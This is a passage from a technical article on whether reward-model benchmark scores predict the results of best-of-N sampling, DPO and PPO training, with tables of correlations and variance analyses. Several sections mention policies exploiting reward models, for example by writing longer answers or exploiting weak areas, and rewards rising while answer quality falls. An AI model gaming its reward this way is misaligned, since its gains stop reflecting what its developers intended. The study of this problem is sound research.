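| ReasonEval-7B | 14.8% | 38.8% | 60.9% | 35.5% | 20.3% | 37.0% |

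Someone choosing a reward model by its score on design A would have picked ArmoRM and solved 37.8% of the problems with 64 samples. Qwen's process reward model ranked eleventh of 14 on that design, but with it they would have solved 52.8%. ReasonEval ranked last, 84 points below ArmoRM, but the two were almost equally good at picking answers.

Design E ranks the reward models differently from design A but is not much more useful. GRM-Gemma-2B has the highest score in column E and the lowest in column M. It almost always scored GPT-4o's rewrite higher than the GPT-4 base model's wrong answers, but it did worse than chance against one answer from the mixture.

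The scores can also be used to test the shared-score formula for longer lists, which estimates accuracy with several wrong answers from accuracy with one. From Qwen's 88.9% on design H, the normal version of the formula predicts about 58% accuracy with nine wrong answers, compared with 59.4% observed. For ArmoRM, it predicts 23%, compared with 20.5% observed. The predictions are within seven percentage points for all 14 reward models, so longer lists alone would produce most of the drop from H to M.

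### Which scoring rule predicts PPO

Kim and colleagues also trained the policies with PPO and measured their accuracy on MATH500. Because of limited computing power, they used only ten of the reward models with the Mistral policy and nine with the Llama policy. The table compares four designs and $\gamma$ itself as predictors, using $r^2$ values derived from the scores in the paper's appendix. The column for Gaokao, a set of 390 problems from Chinese college entrance exams, uses best-of-64 sampling with the Mistral policy.

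| Predictor | Best of 64, Gaokao | PPO, Mistral policy | PPO, Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (human against GPT-4 base model) | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| H (one mixed wrong answer) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| O (three against three, strict) | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| P (three against three, matrix) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| $\gamma$ | | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Designs O and P use the same answers and differ only in the scoring rule. The strict rule tracks $\gamma$ and best-of-N results more closely, while the matrix rule does better for PPO. The researchers' explanation is that best-of-N sampling depends on ranking the top answers precisely, whereas PPO needs a stable learning signal over many answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning for coding agents needs an evaluator that ranks outputs consistently and gives clearly different scores to outputs of different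 quality. The matrix rule tests only the first requirement, because it ignores the size of the score differences.

N's published scores don't look like matrix scores, so designs M and N may not offer a second direct comparison of the strict and matrix rules. Oasst scored 50.6% against one mixed wrong answer, so its average over nine similar pairs should also be near 50%, but the paper gives 27.0%. N may instead use mean reciprocal rank, which the same group used for RewardMATH and which gives 29% when ten answers are ordered at random. If so, only O and P compare the two rules directly.

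Of the sixteen designs, those that matched $\gamma$ more closely generally predicted PPO results better, but the trend reversed among the designs that matched it best. Kim and colleagues connect this result with Goodhart's law and conclude that benchmark builders should use $\gamma$ to check a design but shouldn't try to maximize the match.

The advice is sensible, but the data don't require Goodhart's law to explain them, because nobody had tuned these designs to match $\gamma$. A design that matched $\gamma$ perfectly would predict PPO as well as $\gamma$ does, with an $r^2$ of 0.75 on the Mistral policy, and design O already reaches 0.74. $\gamma$ predicts PPO imperfectly because it comes from best-of-N sampling, which optimizes differently from PPO. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed similarly under best-of-N sampling,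 but two of them quickly led to worse answers during PPO training.

The reversal is also uncertain. PPO accuracy on the Mistral policy ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%, while best-of-64 accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%. A result of 28% on 500 problems has a margin of error of about 4 points, almost as large as the PPO range. Williams's test, which compares two correlations measured on the same cases, gives a p-value of about 0.3 for the difference between O and P, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance with ten reward models. On the Llama policy, the gap shrinks to 0.04.

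### Code and safety

The researchers then built versions of design P for code and safety, with three chosen and three rejected answers per prompt. They tested the nine classifiers on these versions and compared the scores with best-of-16 results for the Llama policy. Unlike in mathematics, the benchmark and the outcome used different prompts. For code, the benchmark used HumanEvalPack, and the outcome was the share of MBPP+ programming tasks solved. Design P predicted the outcome better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did.

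In safety, the outcome was whether the policy correctly refused or answered 200 WildGuardTest prompts, half of them harmful. The $r^2$ was not statistically significant. The rank correlation exceeded 0.6, while RM-Bench's scores had a strong negative correlation with the outcome. With nine reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to meet the usual significance threshold, so a value just above 0.6 is weak support.

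The safety test has two other weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini decided which benchmark answers were acceptable and also judged the policy's answers, so any quirk in its judgement would affect both sets of results and could raise the correlation between them. Three models (Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Dolphin) also supplied 65% of the rejected answers but only 35% of the chosen ones, which gives reward models a style cue that the mathematics experiment had shown to be harmful.

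### How well the findings hold up

With only fourteen reward models, the correlation estimates are imprecise. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.52 to 0.94 for design H's $r^2$ of 0.82, and 0.81 to 0.98 for design M's $r^2$ of 0.94. The evidence is much stronger for the large differences, such as the one between human and rewritten solutions, than for the small ones between J, M and O.

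Two strong process reward models, from Skywork and Qwen, might also have produced the high correlations almost by themselves. Leaving them out lowers $r^2$ on the Mistral policy to 0.08 for design D, 0.66 for H, 0.81 for J and 0.88 for M, but doesn't change the order of the designs.

The benchmark, $\gamma$ and most of the outcomes use the same MATH500 problems, so reward models trained on those problems could have raised the correlations. The Gaokao results reduce this concern, because design O still had an $r^2$ of 0.93 and design A's was still close to zero. But Gaokao is also mathematics, and the outcomes come from only two policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test larger policies or reward models.

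A second version of $\gamma$ adds little independent evidence. It replaces correctness with the scores of a "gold" reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, which the researchers chose because it gave the best results under best-of-64 sampling. That model picked a wrong answer 44% of the time with the Mistral policy, so its scores are a poor substitute for an answer key. On the Llama policy, the published gold version of $\gamma$ is 0.567 times the correctness version, to within rounding, for 12 of the other 13 reward models. Separate measurements wouldn't produce such a constant ratio, which suggests that one set was calculated from the other. This pattern, which the paper doesn't mention, makes the Llama column less reliable than the Mistral one.

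Later papers have cited the study more often than they have repeated it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for example, cites it for the general distinction between accuracy on a fixed test and the performance of a trained policy. The closest independent test is in an older paper with a similar title but from a different team, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). It trained ten reward models from the same base model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each, and then treated each model in turn as the ground truth for the other nine.

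That study also found that using more answers per prompt makes accuracy a better predictor of optimized policies' results, but the effect was small. Using five answers instead of two raised the rank correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. When the researchers fixed the total number of answers, using more answers per prompt was generally better than using more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

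The researchers also tested a limited labelling budget by simulating annotators who sometimes make mistakes and fixing the number of comparisons they could make. For best-of-N sampling, extra answers per prompt still improved the results, but with a small budget they soon stopped helping. For PPO, they gave no significant benefit. A builder with little money for labels therefore has less reason to use long lists of answers than the results for designs J and M suggest.

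The two studies' results conflict on where the answers should come from. In the 2024 study, RewardBench's original answers predicted best-of-N results better than answers sampled from any one of four language models, with a rank correlation of 0.753 against 0.644 to 0.703. The choice of reward models may explain the conflict. The ten models in that study shared a base model and training prompts, so they probably had similar biases about length and style, and a surface cue would have changed all their scores in much the same way. Kim and colleagues used public reward models from many developers, whose biases differ sharply, as the scores of Oasst and GRM-Gemma-2B on design E show. Anyone choosing among public reward models is also comparing models with different biases, so a surface cue in the test can determine which model ranks first.

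## Checking whether the score predicts performance in use

To check whether a benchmark's scores predict performance in use, researchers score many reward models on the benchmark, use each one to select a policy's answers or to train a policy, and measure how good the resulting answers are. They then calculate the correlation between the benchmark scores and the quality of the answers. Kim and colleagues did this for their sixteen mathematics designs, and several other teams have done it for general-purpose benchmarks.

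Testing how well a reward model selects answers takes much less compute than testing how well it trains a policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates its answers once, and every reward model scores the same set. Training needs a separate run for each reward model, so training studies usually include fewer than 20 reward models. Researchers also have to decide how to judge the final answers.

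| Choice | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | Whether a reward model finds the good answers a policy already writes | How the policy changes when it trains on the scores |
| Training on fixed pairs, as in DPO | Whether the reward model's choices make useful training data | Whether a policy would learn to exploit the scores as its answers change |
| Reinforcement learning, such as PPO | Whether the scores lead a policy to better answers | Whether a poor result is due to the reward model or to the training settings |
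| Judging by answer keys | Correctness | Tone, clarity and other qualities without a key |
| Judging by human votes | What people prefer | Errors that voters don't notice |
| Judging by a "gold" reward model | Agreement with a known standard, at low cost | Faults that the gold model shares |

### RewardBench 2: choosing among sixteen answers

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that has learned from examples to follow requests but has had no preference training. It answered prompts from seven public tests of mathematics, code, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat.

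Across the reward models, the average result on these tests correlated at 0.87 with the average RewardBench 2 score. If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models share a base model or training data.

The Factuality domain best predicted the overall result. The Math domain predicted results in mathematics and code especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, but none of the seven tests directly measures the skills they cover.

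The correlation also depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of their 16 answers per prompt were correct. If all 16 answers to a prompt are right, the best and worst reward models get the same result. Even the seven tests stopped correlating with one another, so the researchers chose the weaker policy. Outcome tests, like benchmarks, therefore vary in difficulty, and the correlation of 0.87 may not hold for a developer whose policy rarely makes mistakes on such prompts.

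### RewardBench 2: training with PPO

The same team used 17 of its own reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The table shows eight of them. The best-of-16 column averages the seven tests above, while the PPO column averages nine tests, so scores should be compared only within a column.

| No. | Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
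| 13 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 15 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| 7 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 9 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed preferences | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
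| 12 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1. PPO with each of nine reward models, whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7. DPO on the same kind of preference data reached about the same level (60.3). Among these reward models, a higher benchmark score brought no visible benefit to the policy.

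Model 13 had the highest benchmark score and the best result in best-of-16 sampling, but the policy trained with it ended only 0.4 points above its starting average. Model 9 scored 23 points lower on the benchmark but produced a policy almost six points better. Even model 10, which the researchers had deliberately made bad, did better in training than model 13.

Malik and colleagues attribute these failures to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Models 15 and 7 are the cleanest comparison because they were trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes. The one built on Llama Instruct scored ten points higher on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it finished four points lower. Both bases descend from the same Llama 3.1 8B model and differ only in later training, so the mismatch can arise even between closely related models. All three mismatched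 reward models in the study were built on Llama Instruct, so other bases might behave differently.

A mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts had a smaller effect. The PPO prompts came from Tulu's preference data. The two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's data produced policies averaging 57.0 and 58.5, while model 2, trained on both datasets, produced one averaging 60.4.

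Removing the three deliberately bad models reverses the correlation between published RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results, from 0.72 across all 17 reward models to −0.72 across the remaining 14. The original RewardBench has a correlation of −0.81 for the same 14 models. For best-of-16 sampling, RewardBench 2 still has a positive correlation of 0.66 without the bad models. A benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model and still be a poor guide to choosing among decent ones for PPO.

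For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) from several training runs. A developer would do the same, but this hides any decline later in training, so the results give little information about overoptimization. The researchers advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the highest scorer.

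### A synthetic test of accuracy

Training results are hard to interpret when nobody knows the true reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* avoids this problem by letting one of its own reward models stand in for the truth. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized with the tested reward model, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimized in the same way with the true one. If $J$ is a policy's average true reward, the paper measures

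$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

If the true reward model raises the average from 2 to 6 and the tested one raises it from 2 to 5, the ratio is 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the policy's regret, the share of the possible improvement lost because the tested reward model was imperfect.

On RewardBench's prompts and answers, accuracy predicted this outcome less well for PPO (rank correlation 0.61) than for best-of-N sampling (0.75). The paper calls the link weak because reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Under PPO, the most accurate reward model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, close to the 0.5 it would get if its policy always came second.

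Matching the test prompts to the intended use made accuracy a better predictor of results with best-of-N sampling, but not consistently with PPO. With best-of-N sampling, mathematics results had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts and only 0.29 with accuracy on chat prompts. Under PPO, the correlation between mathematics results and accuracy on mathematics prompts was only 0.15. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training.

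The most informative answers to test on also differed between the two uses. For best-of-N sampling, accuracy predicted results best when the chosen answers were of middling quality and the rejected ones were poor. For PPO, comparing very good answers with middling ones worked better. PPO moves the policy towards answers with high rewards, so as training continues, the reward model has to make distinctions that matter less at the start.

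The paper also calculates what accuracy would show if a reward model's only fault were random noise. Suppose its score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_z$. The share of any increase in the score that reflects a real improvement is then $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2)$. The paper solves the relation with accuracy numerically, but it simplifies to

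$$\text{real share of the gain}=\cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big),$$

where $a$ is pairwise accuracy of at least 50% and $\pi$ is the usual constant. At 90% accuracy, about 90% of the gain is real. At 75%, half of it is real, and at 60%, only about a tenth.

The tested reward models did not all follow this curve. With one choice of true reward, even heavy optimization caused almost no decline, while with another, nearly every tested model eventually made the answers worse, although the accuracies were similar. Accuracy does not distinguish random noise, which makes gains smaller than they appear, from consistent overrating of some kind of bad answer, which can steer a policy towards such answers.

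### Preference Proxy Evaluations: asking people to judge the result

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes as the outcome. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The human-preference part contains 16,038 pairs of answers by 20 language models, taken from Chatbot Arena and voted on by 6,120 people.

The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from five public tests, with 32 answers to each prompt from a single model. Answer keys and programs determine which answers are correct. The researchers generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, which removes cases where the choice of reward model would make little difference.

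The benchmark's validation used nine well-known reward models, each of which built a training set for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer each reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and the answer at a randomly selected rank became the rejected one. Training Llama on each dataset with DPO produced nine policies. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes comparing these policies and three unmodified models.

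The original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an Arena score of 1178. The table shows how far above or below that each trained policy scored. Every score has a 95% margin of error of roughly 10 points.

| Reward model used for training | Points gained or lost |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | +11 |
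| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 |

Four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the original model, but the differences were well within the margin of error. The gap between the best and worst trained policies is clearer. It is 44 points on the Arena scale, which means users would prefer the better policy in about 56% of comparisons.

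Accuracy on the human-preference pairs was the best single predictor of these scores. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 language models as people did had almost no predictive value. On difficult prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest correlation with the human ranking (0.95) but the lowest accuracy on individual pairs (56.6%) among the nine reward models. Averaging over thousands of pairs can produce a good ranking of models from poor individual judgements, but a policy trains on the individual judgements. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a training signal and rank correlation to choose an automatic judge of whole models.

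In the correctness part, mathematics was the most predictive subject, and the area under the ROC curve was a better predictor than the measures taken from best-of-N curves. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted its policy's success better than its average score did, with the correlation reaching 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

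The overall correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it is based on only nine reward models, and its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The results also depend heavily on the two Athene models, which come from a team that overlaps with PPE's. On the difficult prompts, the correlation between published accuracies and Arena scores is 0.71 with the Athene models and 0.28 without them.

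Human voters also reward style. On those same prompts, a baseline that favours longer answers matched people's choices 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine reward models did. It averaged 46% on the correctness part, which is below chance. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the human-preference part became a slightly weaker predictor, while the correctness part predicted the results as well as before.

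Using DPO also limits the result. All the training answers came from the original policy, so no policy could find new answers that its reward model would score too highly. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may require a reward model with different qualities.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

In PPO and similar methods, the size of the score differences determines how strongly each answer changes the policy. Razin and colleagues study this through reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the policy's own answers:

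$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to prompt $x$. In an invented example, a policy is equally likely to give any of four answers to a prompt, and two reward models score all four.

| Answer | True reward | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
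| 1 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.0001 | 0.097 |

In a simple form of policy-gradient training, the first step pushes the policy towards an answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. For answer 1, this is 0.25 × (0.530 − 0.515) ≈ 0.004 with P and 0.25 × (0.900 − 0.375) ≈ 0.13 with Q. The push towards the best answer is therefore 35 times as strong with Q, even though Q ranks all the poor answers in the wrong order. In best-of-4 sampling the difference disappears, because both reward models give answer 1 the highest score.

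Multiplying P's scores by a large number would solve the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on a common scale, though, a reward model can give nearly equal scores to the answers the policy writes, because most of its score range may separate kinds of answers the policy never writes.

The researchers prove that raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes at least a certain time. This minimum is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so it is ten times longer when the variance is 1,000 times smaller. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model in the proof gives a very high score to one good answer, much as Q does.

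They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
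| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first two epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training directly on the true reward. This advantage was temporary because gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse. Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures come from only a few models, one of them deliberately extreme, so they illustrate the theory better than they predict what a typical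 developer would find.

A benchmark built from the dataset's answers would have ranked the table's third model higher than its first, although the third was less accurate on the answers the policy wrote. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the third were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimization.

The best reward model also depended on the policy. The researchers trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and none was best for every policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but it did not raise true reward the most because it was inaccurate. Low variance might help explain why model 13 trained the Tulu policy so badly, since a reward model can separate a benchmark's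 answers well and still give similar scores to one policy's answers.

### Tests with newer policies

Some members of the same group have since studied which ranking errors harm training, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors can help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the policy produces the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training on the true rewards makes the mediocre answer dominant at first, and progress can then stall for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 prevents this stall.

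Other errors have little effect because the policy rarely writes the answers involved, or because those answers score below the policy's average. The researchers used the second case to define harm-aware accuracy, which counts an item as correct if every rejected answer scores below either the chosen answer or the average of the policy's own answers. For example, if the policy's answers average 0.6, scoring a rejected answer 0.4 and the chosen one 0.3 no longer counts as a mistake, since training would generally make the policy less likely to write either.

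Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models, using ArmoRM as the true reward. The policies came from the Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families and had 1 to 3 billion parameters. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. The pattern was similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 and when a GPT model judged the policies' answers, so ArmoRM's preferences alone don't explain the weak results.

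*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a larger training project, similarly reports that higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. The size of the reward model mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward partly by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

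Newer specialized benchmarks are reported to predict performance in use better, but the evidence is thin. Ma and colleagues report that Personalized RewardBench predicts both best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. Scores on *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for long counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results averaged over four policies, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that only about nine reward models were tested, too few to establish that PRMB is the better predictor. The best-of-N results also measured textual similarity to a reference counsellor's reply, which may differ from how helpful a reply would be.

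The reasons a generative judge gives for its verdicts may matter in training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The judges had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks, including the pairwise form of RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%). The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

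Lai and colleagues then scored judges by the share of items on which both the verdict and the reasons were right, according to Gemini 3 Pro. Across the judges they had used for training, this score had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policies' average results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Most of this apparent advantage comes from RRM-32B, a bad judge that the stricter score detected and ordinary accuracy missed. Checking the reasons still looks useful for the other six judges, where the published results give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy.
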